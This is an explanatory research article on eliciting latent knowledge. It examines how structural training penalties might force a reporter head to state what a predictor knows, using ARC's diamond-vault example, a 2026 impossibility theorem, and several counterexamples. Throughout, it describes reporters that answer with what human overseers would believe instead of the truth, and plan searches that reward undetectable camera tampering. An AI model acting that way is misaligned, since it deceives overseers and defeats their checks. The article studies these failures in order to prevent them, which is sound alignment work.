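# Structural penalties meant to make question-answering heads report what a predictor knows

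## What a reporter is and why training data cannot pick the honest one

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report truthfully what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its present form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI safety. The problem is difficult because people can grade only the answers they can check, and a model that gives whatever answer a person would believe earns the same grades as a model that reports the facts.

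Some proposed remedies add a term to the training loss, the number that training minimizes. An ordinary loss depends on whether the model's answers match the labels, while the added term, called a structural penalty or regularizer, depends on how the model produces those answers, such as how many parameters it uses, how long it computes, or which of another model's intermediate results it reads. The hope is that an honest model and a merely convincing one differ in these respects even where their answers agree.

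### The diamond in the vault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. No person can work the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so the owner leaves them to an AI system. The core of that system is a predictor, a model trained to predict what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge how good predicted footage looks, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure goes through many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

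The search scores plans only on footage, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan may get round any set of sensors. It would also be odd for the owner to need extra equipment to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

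A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage after someone has tampered with the camera, so that it no longer shows the room, must have taken the tampering into account somewhere. The proposal is to extract that information with a reporter, a second output head that reads the predictor's activations (the intermediate values that make up its latent state) and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter is honest, the owner can reject any plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the theft would have worked.

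Training the reporter requires labelled answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand. ARC's baseline strategy therefore has a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does. The AI may try to tamper with the camera, as long as its attempts are clumsy enough for people to recognize. The trainer hopes that a reporter that answers these easy cases well will also answer honestly on cases that no person can follow.

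### The direct translator and the human simulator

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on which reporters the training could produce, and so on how the predictor works inside. Christiano and colleagues make the simple assumption that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which, together with probabilities for each dependence. Some of the variables are the actions and the footage from before and after them. Others could include the presence of the diamond or the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the actions and the earlier footage at their actual values, computes the joint probability distribution of all the remaining variables, and reads off its forecast for the later footage. If the camera will show a diamond only because a robber is about to interfere with it, that interference has to appear somewhere in the joint distribution.

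The person who labels the data also reasons with a Bayes net, but hers has different variables. She watches both parts of the footage, looks at the actions, infers values for her variables and uses the relevant ones to answer the question.

Training could produce a reporter called the direct translator, which converts the variables the predictor has already worked out into the human's variables. Suppose the human has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", and the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator loops over the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human's variable to match. It then answers from the human's variables as the human would.

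The human simulator takes much less from the predictor: the actions, the first part of the footage and the forecast for the second part. From these it works out what a person would conclude on seeing them, and answers that. With z for the predictor's latent state, the two can be written as

direct translator: answer = A(T(z))

human simulator: answer = A(H(footage(z), actions))

where T is the translation from the predictor's variables to the human's, H is the inference a person would make from the footage and the actions, and A is the last step, which both share, of reading an answer off the human's variables.

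In every training example, the person reached the right conclusion from the footage, so the direct translator T and the human simulator H give the same answer. The two reporters therefore have identical loss on the entire training set. Which one gradient descent (the standard procedure of adjusting parameters step by step to lower the loss) finds depends on the biases of the training process. Mistakes in the labels make things worse, because H copies them and incurs no loss, while T incurs a loss for giving the correct answer.

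The two reporters give different answers when the search finds a plan whose tampering leaves no traces a person would recognise. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two worlds that look the same on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator says "yes, it is still there" for both, because it bases its answer only on the footage and the actions, and neither reveals the theft. The direct translator says "yes" for the safe diamond and "no" for the stolen one. Screening plans with the human simulator's answers therefore rejects nothing that would pass a careful look at the footage, and the search still rewards tampering that a person can't detect.

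### Better labels do not settle it

Collecting labels that the human simulator gets wrong rules out some dishonest reporters but not all of them. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the data from her knowledge of what she did. If the camera software has a hundred holes that a person could think of, she may exploit one that an onlooker doesn't consider. A reporter that imitates the onlooker then makes errors in training, but a reporter that checks for all hundred, doing the best inference it can with human concepts, makes none. That second reporter fails later, when the AI exploits a quirk of transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless, because the human's net contains nothing of the kind.

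Christiano and colleagues extend this argument. They suppose that AI assistants help people do science and so enlarge the human's net, and they assume the assistants are safe and honest. The bad reporter then becomes the one that does its best inference in the best model people can reach with that help. It escapes detection if gradient descent acquires some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow, which they find plausible. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may be far easier to train than one that can also explain why. They also consider a procedure that searches directly for the most predictive change to the human's net. In the worst case, the most predictive net has no variable for "diamond", so people can use it to label only the footage. At each step, the better data rules out the old bad reporter but still allows a slightly more capable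 one.

The name "human simulator" can mislead. The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that the bad reporter need not want to look good to people. Its defect is that it draws its own conclusions from the footage instead of reading the predictor's, so it is competent only on questions roughly like the labelled ones. It might reason as a human does, but it could also use other concepts and still answer every training question correctly. On this view, training aims to produce a reporter that is structured to look up answers in the predictor, and no choice of objective guarantees that structure. A penalty that catches only close imitations of human thought would therefore miss other bad reporters.

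### The objection that Bayes nets are too simple

Real neural networks surely do not run textbook inference on a single Bayes net. They mix heuristics, correlations and perhaps deduction, and they may use quite different methods in different situations. Christiano and colleagues agree but still defend the Bayes net as a test case. They want a training strategy that works however the predictor reasons, and a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so the strategy has to work for it too. They add that a real predictor would probably do something like Bayes-net inference among other things, and that they do not see how the added complexity would make honesty easier to train. They also tried other simple models of reasoning, including deduction in propositional logic, and found similar counterexamples.

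This answers the objection, given their goal, but it is weaker as a forecast. A strategy that fails on the Bayes-net case might still succeed on nearly every network that people actually train, and reasoning about test cases cannot tell us the proportion on which it would work. They expect that messier systems will eventually require experiments.

### The penalized loss

If the answers cannot separate the two reporters, the remaining option is to look at how the reporter computes them. Most of the penalties in ARC's report share one form:

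total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The answer loss is zero when the human labeller finds the answer good and positive otherwise. The penalty may depend on the question, on the predictor's latent state and on the reporter's parameters, and λ is a number that sets how heavily it counts; the pseudocode uses 0.1. With error-free data both reporters have the same answer loss, so it cancels when one subtracts one total from the other:

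total(translator) − total(simulator) = λ × (penalty(translator) − penalty(simulator))

Training that fully minimises the total loss therefore produces whichever reporter has the lower penalty, however small λ is. The approach depends on whether some measurable feature of the computation is reliably lower for direct translation.

The same subtraction shows how much labelling error a penalty can tolerate. If copying the labellers' mistakes saves the simulator an average of ε in answer loss, the translator still has the lower total loss as long as λ times the difference between their penalties is larger than ε. Raising λ increases this tolerance, but a reporter may then start to give up correct answers to reduce its penalty. Christiano and colleagues treat data quality as the lesser worry because a penalty that favours the translator on perfect data will also favour it on slightly imperfect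 data. They also suggest ways to keep errors rare, such as assigning loss to an answer only when an alternative is unambiguously better, or having an AI critic point out how a labeller might be wrong.

### What counts as a counterexample

ARC tests proposals of this kind on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, which is a specific way the predictor and the human might reason. The builder then says which reporter training ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may reply that the scenario is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If neither reply works, the builder needs a new strategy.

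To win, the breaker must show that the model gives a clearly wrong answer to a question it understands, even though it knows the answer is wrong. We can assume the model understands the question if it can predict how people would answer all sorts of hypothetical questions about the same terms. The answer must be wrong about something concrete, such as whether a diamond is still in the room. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowing. They rely on fairly uncontroversial cases, where some feature of the computation tracks a fact in the world and the model predicts well because of it. One such case is a predictor that forecasts a diamond on camera because its plan puts a fake there.

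A test case counts no matter how unlikely it is. ARC's reason is that a method that works on present systems may fail soon after systems pass human ability, leaving little time to find another. So in this literature, a proposal is "broken" once somebody has described a possible world where it fails, which is much easier than showing that it would fail in practice.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a strategy to survive every counterexample already known, including worlds in which the predictor's net is arbitrarily larger than the human's, direct translation takes arbitrarily much computation, and human simulation still takes little. ARC received 197 proposals and reported awarding 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

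### Charging for complexity and for time

The simplest structural penalty is on complexity, measured for instance by the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. The human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, a way to do inference in it, and a way to find the footage in the predictor's latent state. The direct translator needs only definitions of human concepts in terms of the predictor's variables, and only a few of those for a single narrow question, so with a small predictor it is probably the smaller of the two. But the translator's definitions can grow along with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends on the human's model, which stays the same. For example, a reporter that counts the people in a room needs more complex definitions as the predictor goes from representing the room as rigid bodies to molecules, atoms, and then fields. Christiano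 and colleagues call this example unrealistic, and the growth in it must stop because physics has only so many layers. However, they see no obvious limit on how complex translation could get for other mismatches, and they give a worked case in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world of cells on a grid. In practice the simulator may add even less complexity, since a predictor of scenes with people in them already models people, and the reporter could reuse that part.

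A penalty on computation time may also fail to select the honest reporter. It could favor the translator, which looks up results the predictor has already computed, over the human simulator, which has to do inference across the human's net to answer even one question. But with 10¹³ variables in the predictor, the translator might have to read a great many of them for almost any question, and that is slow even if each takes hardly any work. The translator could still be faster if inference in the human's net is hard too. A simulator that does its best on hard problems will keep spending time, and reusing finished inference could save more as the predictor grows. That requires training questions that are hard to infer from the footage and easy to look up. Encrypted text is hard to infer, but the predictor probably couldn't decrypt it either, which would leave the translator nothing to look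 up. If the training set contains only inference that is fairly easy for the simulator, the simulator's computation time stays fixed while the translator's rises with the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much less secure than their earlier ones. They cannot rule out a clever dataset on which honesty is faster, and they would settle for a weaker result, a reporter that at least contains direct translation as a useful step.

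### The impossibility theorem of 2026

Complexity and time are properties of the computation, and ARC suspected early on that a solution would need to use properties of this kind. Its contest guidance advised entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that the loss should include a term that depends on the model's structure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves a result that makes this suspicion precise.

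They describe the training environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of causally linked variables with special nodes for an agent's decisions and the utility it receives. The agent gets a question about a variable Y and chooses an answer D. If the developers cannot observe Y, the utility depends instead on an evaluator's best guess E about Y, based on what the evaluator can see. The agent scores 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. An answer is honest if it is the most probable value of Y according to the agent's own causal model, given what the agent observes. An agent that answers with the evaluator's guess is an evaluation simulator, which is ARC's human simulator with the human replaced by any checking mechanism. Their example is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. It could learn which code is correct or what the engineer would say, and these differ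 only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

An agent here is a map from each distribution the environment might have to a policy, which is a rule for choosing answers from observations. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on every one of them. They prove that if the evaluator never errs on the training distributions but does err on some other distribution, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output the evaluation simulator.

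The proof compares a utility U, which rewards the most probable true value of Y, with a utility Ũ, which rewards agreement with the evaluator. The two have the same optimal policies as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. An agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U on the training distributions, so it counts as robustly capable, but it repeats the evaluator's error on the distribution where the evaluator errs. A strategy that might output any capable agent might output this one. The theorem does not establish how likely that is.

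In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues describe this as an impossibility for any feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour". The key condition in the proof is indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The result concerns behaviour because the formalism defines an agent only as a map from distributions to policies, and the training data are records of a distribution, a policy, the observed variables and the utility. Two networks that compute the same map in different ways therefore count as one agent.

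The theorem therefore does not rule out penalties on internals. If a penalty gives an honest agent and an evaluation simulator different scores, the strategy may no longer be indifferent between them. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's inner workings, as a direction for later work. But such a penalty can easily favor the wrong one. With a large enough predictor, the complexity penalty favors the simulator. And because the definition of indifference depends on what developers know, a penalty helps them little if nobody can predict which one it will favor. They need an argument that the honest agent will get the lower penalty.

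Another of their results holds whatever information the training strategy uses. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training utility is an evaluation simulator. In that case, a structural penalty can help only by making the reporter score worse on the feedback, which is the tradeoff between λ and ε above.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. The impossibility is more striking because it arises even without any problem of translation. A penalty could therefore single out the honest agent in their setting and still fail in ARC's, where penalties on complexity and time fail because translating between two very different nets is complex and slow.

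## Penalties for reading late stages of the predictor's computation

The penalties on complexity and computing time apply only to the reporter's own computation. It can read the predictor's results without penalty, including the forecast footage that a human simulator depends on. But the predictor computes that footage last, after working out where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing a reporter for depending on "downstream" variables, meaning those the predictor computes late. They find it suspicious if a reporter needs the finished footage to say whether there is a diamond in the room.

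### The screen that later rips

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. Long after he has gone, the screen rips, and anyone watching the footage can tell there was a theft. Both reporters correctly answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is in the room, so an example like this could appear in the training set without distinguishing between them.

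The direct translator needs less of the predictor's computation than the human simulator does. It can answer once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The human simulator needs the later computation of whether the screen rips, because a person who saw an intact screen would have answered "yes".

This comparison assumes that the predictor computes facts roughly in chronological order, as a forward simulation does. To answer a question about time T, the translator then needs only the computation up to T, while the simulator needs everything that could affect the footage. Inference in a Bayes net does not have to proceed in that order, and the translator would not have this advantage if the predictor started from the final events. The advantage also shrinks for questions about the last moments of the footage.

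### What the reporter pays for

The training procedure has these steps:

1. Draw a training example (the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage) and have a person pose a question about it.
2. Run the predictor and record its activations.
3. Let the reporter choose which activations to read, and have it answer the question.
4. Have a person grade the answer, which gives the answer loss.
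5. Add up the computation needed to produce every activation the reporter read, including all the earlier results that those activations depend on.
6. Add the reporter's own computation, multiply the sum by λ, add the result to the answer loss, and adjust the reporter to reduce the total.

For a reporter that reads a set S of activations, the penalty is

penalty = cost of computing S from the inputs + cost of the reporter's own computation

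Reading early activations lowers the first term of the penalty but saves no actual computing, because the predictor runs to the end anyway to produce the footage the search needs to rank plans. The penalty applies separately to each question, so training favors reporters with a low average penalty per answer.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a neural network and preferring the heads that branch off early. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used a related experimental method, examining activations layer by layer, and found that the middle layers stood out.

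Without the second term, which counts the reporter's own computation, the penalty would be easy to avoid. A reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and the random numbers it draws, which take almost no computation to produce, and then derive all the predictor's results itself. It could even rebuild the footage this way, so the translator and the simulator would both have penalties of about zero. With the second term, rebuilding a result adds about as much to the penalty as reading it.

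Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor's computation takes 100 equal steps. In the ripped screen case, the theft becomes certain at step 40, and whether a person will notice it becomes certain at step 90. If each reporter also uses 5 steps, the translator's total is 45 and the simulator's is 95, a difference of half the predictor's full run. With λ at 0.1, the penalty adds 0.05 more to the simulator's loss than to the translator's. If every training example looked like this one, the translator would have the lower total loss as long as copying the labellers' mistakes lowered the simulator's average answer loss by less than 0.05.

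The charge also answers part of the objection to penalizing time alone, which was that the simulator's work stays fixed while the translator's grows with the predictor. Let N be the cost of the predictor's full run. Suppose the truth becomes certain after a fraction f of the run and the person's belief after a fraction b, and let r_T and r_H be the translator's and the simulator's own computation. The translator is cheaper when

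r_T − r_H < (b − f) × N

The right-hand side grows with N, whereas it would be zero under a penalty on time alone. In the example b − f is 0.5, so the translator's penalty stays lower for any size of predictor as long as translation takes less than about half as much computation as prediction. Nothing guarantees this, and a translator that has to gather small pieces of information from all over a huge predictor could still incur the larger penalty.

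### Giving the reporter only the noise

Christiano and colleagues also describe a version in which the reporter's running time is the only charge. It relies on the way their example predictor, a variational autoencoder, produces its latent state. A model of this kind describes a situation by a list of numbers z and generates footage from the list. It draws these numbers one after another, each from a distribution that depends on the ones before. To make a draw, the computer takes a random number from a standard bell curve and transforms it. In the simplest form,

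z_i = m_i + s_i × ε_i

where ε_i is the random number, and m_i and s_i are a mean and a spread that the network computes from the earlier footage, the actions and the numbers already drawn. The noise ε, the footage and the actions together determine all of z. But to get the fortieth number in the list, one first has to compute the numbers it depends on.

In this version the reporter receives ε, the earlier footage and the actions, but not z. The penalty is the time it takes to answer from them:

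penalty = running time of reporter(question, ε, earlier footage, actions)

A reporter that uses a late variable has to take the time to compute everything before it, so the penalty for reading downstream doesn't have to be tracked separately. The published pseudocode passes z to the reporter inside the penalty. This must be a mistake, because the reporter would then have every variable without computing any of them, and only the ordinary penalty on time would remain.

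The pseudocode also doesn't give the reporter the predictor's parameters, which are needed to compute m_i and s_i. Presumably the reporter should be able to call the predictor's own functions, with the computation they use counted as usual, since otherwise it would have to learn a copy of the predictor.

The other detail is that, during training, the reporter works on latent states from the predictor's posterior, the distribution over z that the predictor computes after it has also seen the later footage. The m_i and s_i used to draw z depend on that footage. The reporter can't rebuild z without it, but giving the reporter the footage gives it exactly what the human simulator needs. One fix would be to take z from the posterior and solve for the noise that would have produced the same z without the later footage, which is ε_i = (z_i − m_i) / s_i with m_i and s_i computed from the earlier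 footage and the actions alone. The reporter would then have to work forward from causes in training, as it must when it screens a new plan whose later footage does not exist yet.

### The robber who steals only if nobody will notice

A reporter penalized for every step does best to read the predictor's variables gradually, from the beginning, and to stop when reading on would add more to the penalty than the expected improvement in its answer is worth. It can stop sooner if it finds an argument that what it has already read settles the question. The argument can be weaker than a proof, such as a fast, rough simulation that sometimes gives a confident enough answer. With a very large predictor, reading each further variable adds so much to the penalty that even a small chance of skipping the rest can justify a long search for such an argument.

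An honest reporter stops reading only when it finds an argument about the diamond itself. Another reporter could also stop when it finds an argument that the person will *believe* the diamond is in the room. If the truth becomes certain at step t and the person's belief at step b, the second reporter reads only up to the smaller of t and b. Apart from the extra computation needed to look for both kinds of argument, its penalty is never larger than the honest reporter's, and is smaller whenever b comes before t.

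Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which b does come first. A robber plans to steal the diamond, but only if he can do so undetected. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and he leaves no clue that a person could find. At that point, it is already certain that nobody watching will think he has stolen the diamond, although he may still decide not to steal it.

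In the same invented units, suppose the person's belief becomes certain at step 20, when the tampering succeeds, and the theft becomes certain at step 60. The stop-early reporter answers "yes, the diamond is in the room" after 20 steps, while the translator reads on to step 60 and answers "no". The penalty favors the wrong answer here because the person's belief becomes certain before the theft does. In the case of the ripped screen, the theft became certain first and the penalty favored honesty.

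A reporter can stop even earlier. Christiano and colleagues point out that it only needs to establish that the person is very unlikely to be very confident that the diamond is gone. People label only the questions they feel sure about, so a "yes" can be marked wrong only when the labeller is sure of a theft. Not being sure of a theft is an easier condition to meet than being confident that the diamond is safe, and a rough simulation could establish it sooner.

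The robber example matters even if it looks contrived, because the vault's own AI can do the same thing. The search can find a plan that first makes detection impossible and only then loses the diamond. If this were the only kind of tampering that made the reporter answer "yes", the search would select for it. Such plans could then be common among those that reach the owner, even if the situation rarely arises by chance.

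### When the shortcut pays off in training

Training will produce the stop-early reporter only if the shortcut saves computation on the training set without increasing the answer loss. The labels are correct by assumption, so the training set can't include the robber's successful theft. The counterexample instead requires training examples in which the person's belief becomes certain before the truth does, and the two turn out to agree.

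Such examples are easy to invent. Suppose a burglar outside the vault is considering a ventilation shaft that the camera does not cover. By step 30 the predictor has determined that nothing he might do would show in the footage, so the person will say that the diamond is there. At step 50 the predictor computes that he gives up and goes home. The diamond is safe, so the person's answer is right, though she never knew about the burglar.

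The table compares the three reporters on the invented cases. Each entry gives the answer and the step at which the reporter can stop reading.

| Case | Truth certain | Belief certain | Direct translator | Human simulator | Stop-early reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen rips (in training) | 40 | 90 | "no", 40 | "no", 90 | "no", 40 |
| Burglar gives up (in training) | 50 | 30 | "yes", 50 | "yes", 30 | "yes", 30 |
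| Robber steals unseen (after training) | 60 | 20 | "no", 60 | "yes", 20 | "yes", 20 |

If the two training cases are equally common, the translator reads 45 steps on average, the simulator 60 and the stop-early reporter 35. If the translator and the simulator each use 5 steps of their own, and the stop-early reporter uses 8 because it looks for both kinds of argument, the totals are 50, 65 and 43. All three give perfect answers in training, so training that fully minimizes the loss produces the stop-early reporter, which then fails on the third case.

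More generally, the shortcut lowers the loss if

p × s > c

where p is the share of training questions on which the belief becomes certain first, s is the average number of steps saved on those questions, and c is the extra cost per question of looking for arguments about belief. With s = 20 and c = 3, as in the example, the shortcut pays once p exceeds 15 percent. With a predictor a thousand times larger, s would be about 20,000. If c depends mainly on the person's model of the world and so stays at 3, the threshold falls to 0.015 percent. Removing some of the examples that reward the shortcut would therefore help less and less as predictors grow. It would also be difficult to find those examples, because whoever curates the data would have to know in what order the predictor works things out.

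The other remedy is to add examples that punish the shortcut, such as thefts that a trusted operator carried out and labelled. The limit on better labels described earlier applies here too, because the reporter could stop reading the predictor's computation as soon as it is certain what somebody with the operators' knowledge would conclude.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* describes a similar shortcut in a simpler setting. Suppose one trains a model of spheres bouncing around in a box, and most spheres in the training data collide only with their near neighbours. A preference for fast models favours one that checks only nearby pairs for collisions, and this model fails once the spheres mix. A preference for simple models favours the general rule, because an exception for distant pairs would take extra description. The essay also notes that training data with enough mixing would teach the fast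 model the general rule. This works for spheres because anyone can record what they do. For the vault, the equivalent data would be correctly labelled examples of tampering that no person can detect, and the problem exists because people don't have such examples.

The essay also raises the problem that if λ is large enough, the best model is a lookup table of memorized answers. Such a table would need only the question and the predictor's inputs, so it would incur no downstream penalty for the rest of the predictor's run. A reader commented on the essay that a table is not always the fastest option, since a circuit that looks up one of n entries needs a depth of about log n. For a billion entries, though, that is only about 30 layers. To exclude tables, the loss must also penalize complexity, which favors the human simulator when translation is complex.

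### How much of the idea survives

The downstream penalty has failed by the rules of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) game. Contest entrants proposed other ways to use the difference in what the two reporters need to read, such as counting the activations each one reads. ARC found that almost exactly the same counterexample applies whenever the reporter can choose which activations to read as it goes. The counterexample came up again with proposals to reward reporters whose answers help a person predict future footage. A human simulator does well at that, though matching the footage takes it extra computation. ARC expected any attempt to exploit this extra computation to lead back to predictors that can tell tampering has succeeded before they know the truth.

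But the reporter that scores best in the counterexample is not the human simulator that the penalty was designed to exclude. On the ripped screen it translates directly, because that incurs a smaller penalty there. If the training set contains enough such cases, the trained reporter has to include direct translation as well as the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues think that getting this far may be a large part of the difficulty, because the translation would then exist inside a trained model and someone might find a way to extract it. They put the chance that improved penalties would make the typical bad reporter work like this at under 50 percent, and they are most optimistic about combining the downstream penalty with the time penalty and consistency checks.

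Which reporter training produces depends on how often, in the training set, the person's belief becomes certain before the truth does. If it nearly always did, the reporter with the lowest penalty would be a human simulator that stops early and does no translation. Nobody has measured how often this happens for a real predictor and a real set of questions.

A predictor that learns while it runs poses a further problem. It might, for example, train a small special-purpose model of how the objects in a room interact, and some of its knowledge would then be in that inner model. To get at this knowledge, the reporter would have to train an inner reporter of its own. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a penalty on late variables would also make the inner reporter depend on the early parts of the inner model. They don't find this very plausible, because searching for an inner reporter takes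 far more computation than running it once to answer the question. A penalty on the total computation would mostly favor searches that use less of it, and would have little effect on what the resulting inner reporter reads.

Even so, the version that gives the reporter only the noise is among the penalties Christiano and colleagues would try if they had to handle a powerful system at short notice. They would train many reporters under different combinations of penalties and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. The downstream penalty then wouldn't have to select an honest reporter every time, as long as at least one of them reports each theft. In the robber's case, at least one would have to read past the point where the person's belief is already certain, even though training penalized it for each further step.

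## Penalties for reading many of the predictor's activations

The downstream penalty depends on how late in the predictor's computation a reporter reads. Several entrants to the contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed instead to restrict how much it reads. A human simulator needs the predicted footage or something equivalent to it, while a direct translator needs only the results relevant to the question. If training left a reporter reading enough to translate but too little to simulate, it could score well only by answering honestly.

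ARC lists six people under this heading: Bryan Chen, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis. It described the entries by family and left the entrants to post their own texts, so it did not match each version to a name. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* gives some of the prizes: $5,000 for Shakhova, $10,000 for Hilton and another $5,000 for Hilton with Holly Mandel. ARC would have paid Karnofsky $15,000, but he sat on its board and was ineligible. These sums may include other ideas, since Karnofsky also appears under a different family.

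### Four versions of the restriction

The entries used four devices, often in combination:

- A penalty on the number of the predictor's variables that the reporter depends on.
- A second model, called a reconstructor, that sees the same activations as the reporter and tries to predict parts of the footage. The reporter's penalty rises when the reconstructor succeeds.
- A change to the reporter's architecture, so that it has to do large parts of its computation after seeing only a small portion of the activations.
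- A random subset of the activations for each of many reporters, in the hope that some of them will answer honestly.

With the count, the loss for one question is

total loss = answer loss + λ × (number of activations read)

Like the downstream penalty, the penalty on the number of activations read needs to be combined with a penalty on the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, a reporter could read one narrow early stage of the predictor and recompute the later stages itself.

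The reconstructor measures what the activations reveal instead of how many there are. One way to write its penalty is

penalty = error of a guess made without the activations − error of the reconstructor

The penalty is zero if the reconstructor can learn nothing about the footage from the activations. An honest reporter cannot quite reach zero, because the labels in the training set are correct. In that set, the true position of the diamond also determines what a person concludes from the footage, so a reconstructor that can tell the diamond is on its pedestal will guess that the camera shows a diamond. The penalty can distinguish the two reporters only by details that the answer does not reveal, such as where a shadow falls. The reconstructor must also have limited computing power, because if it can run the later part of the predictor, it can recover much of the footage from the activations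 that a translator reads.

The architectural change presumably works because a simulator has to start from the footage to infer what a person would believe. A reporter that runs most of its layers with one percent of the activations has little to infer from until the end. A translator might still be able to answer if that one percent included what it needed.

Each device therefore leaves open how the activations are chosen. The reporter could choose them separately for each input, the training procedure could fix them in advance, or they could be chosen at random. ARC has a different counterexample for each case.

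### When the reporter chooses

If the reporter can choose which activations to read on each input, these penalties fail in the case of the robber who tampers with the camera first, much as the downstream penalty did. The Alignment Research Center points out that it sometimes takes fewer activations to determine what the person will believe than to determine what is true. On those inputs, the reporter with the lowest penalty reads the smaller set and reports the belief.

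Tampering can make a person's belief differ from the truth, and it probably reduces the number of activations needed to predict that belief. While the camera works, the footage depends on everything that happens in front of it. Once a robber has made the camera play a recording, nothing in the room affects the picture, and a single activation that indicates the recording is playing may determine what the person will see. But whether the diamond is still there continues to depend on the robber, the locks and the guards.

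A penalty on the number of activations read does not depend on the order in which the predictor computes them. Suppose the predictor computes whether a theft occurred before it computes the state of the camera. A penalty for reading late activations would then favor the translator, but a penalty on the number read would still favor the reporter that reads the one activation about the recording. Penalizing both would fail when the robber tampers with the camera first and the tampering is also simpler to detect than the theft.

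As with late reading, the shortcut has to save more activations on some training questions than it adds on the rest. In an invented example, a burglar lurks outside the camera's view and then goes home. A translator needs 12 activations to follow his route and his decision, but 3 are enough to establish that nothing he does will show on camera. A mixed reporter could use one of those 3 to check whether there is a burglar, then report the belief if there is one and translate on ordinary days. It reads 9 fewer activations than a translator in each burglar case and one more on each ordinary day, so it reads fewer on average once burglar cases make up more than 10 percent of the training set.

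A reconstructor doesn't remove the problem. It can draw much of the picture from the activations that record where the diamond sits and how the light falls on it. From a single activation meaning that nothing unusual will appear on camera, it can recover only that the scene will look normal. That activation can be enough to predict the person's belief, and reading it incurs the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues similarly worry that a search for a single informative neuron could turn up a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron. They suggest that examining how it relates to other neurons might rule it out. That is plausible when the neurons are few and their relations are easy to understand, but much less so when the predictor's concepts don't match human ones.

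ARC was unsure whether to award prizes to proposals that fail in this way. The failures are technically new counterexamples, because penalties based on a count, a reconstructor or late reading can select different reporters on the same input, but they have the same structure as the old one. Most entries had other components that required a more complicated counterexample, so ARC rarely had to decide.

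### When the set is fixed

The mixed reporter saves activations only because it can read different ones on different inputs. A designer can prevent this saving by giving each question its own list of activations, which the reporter reads on every input. The list can still be learned in training, with a penalty on its length. A reporter that combined translation with the shortcut would need the activations for both, so its list would be at least as long as the translator's.

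Penalizing a reporter for reading many activations works if the predictor keeps each kind of fact in a predictable place. In the Game of Life example of Christiano and colleagues, the predictor tracks every cell of a grid at every time step. The people in that world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the totals by imagining objects such as gliders, patterns of five live cells that move diagonally. To answer whether there is a glider at location (4, 10) at time 30, a reporter that translates what the predictor knows looks at the cells around that location at that time. A glider fits into a 3 by 3 square, so 25 cells cover it and a border around it. A reporter limited to those 25 cells can't compute the total for a block of a million, so it can't simulate a person who sees only the totals.

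If the predictor also stores the totals as activations, the two lists are closer in length. Over 100 time steps one block gives a person 100 numbers, so a simulator's list might have 100 entries, compared with the translator's 25. The translator's list is still shorter, but the difference depends on the size of the objects. Christiano and colleagues consider human objects made of many more cells, where translation must check each cell in the pattern, while people's observations become coarser as the objects grow. Their point is about computing time, but it also applies to the number of activations read. For an object of 10,000 cells, the translator's list would have 10,000 entries, while the simulator's could still have about 100.

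ARC's own counterexample drops the assumption that each kind of fact has a fixed place. Its predictor keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language. The position of a given kind of fact in the list depends on what else the predictor has inferred and in what order, or on details so minor that the position is essentially random. In one situation, claim 17 might be that the diamond has left the pedestal. In another, the predictor first records a van, a power cut and a broken window, and the same fact becomes claim 4,203. A reporter that always reads claim 17 gets the fact about the diamond in the first situation and something irrelevant in the second.

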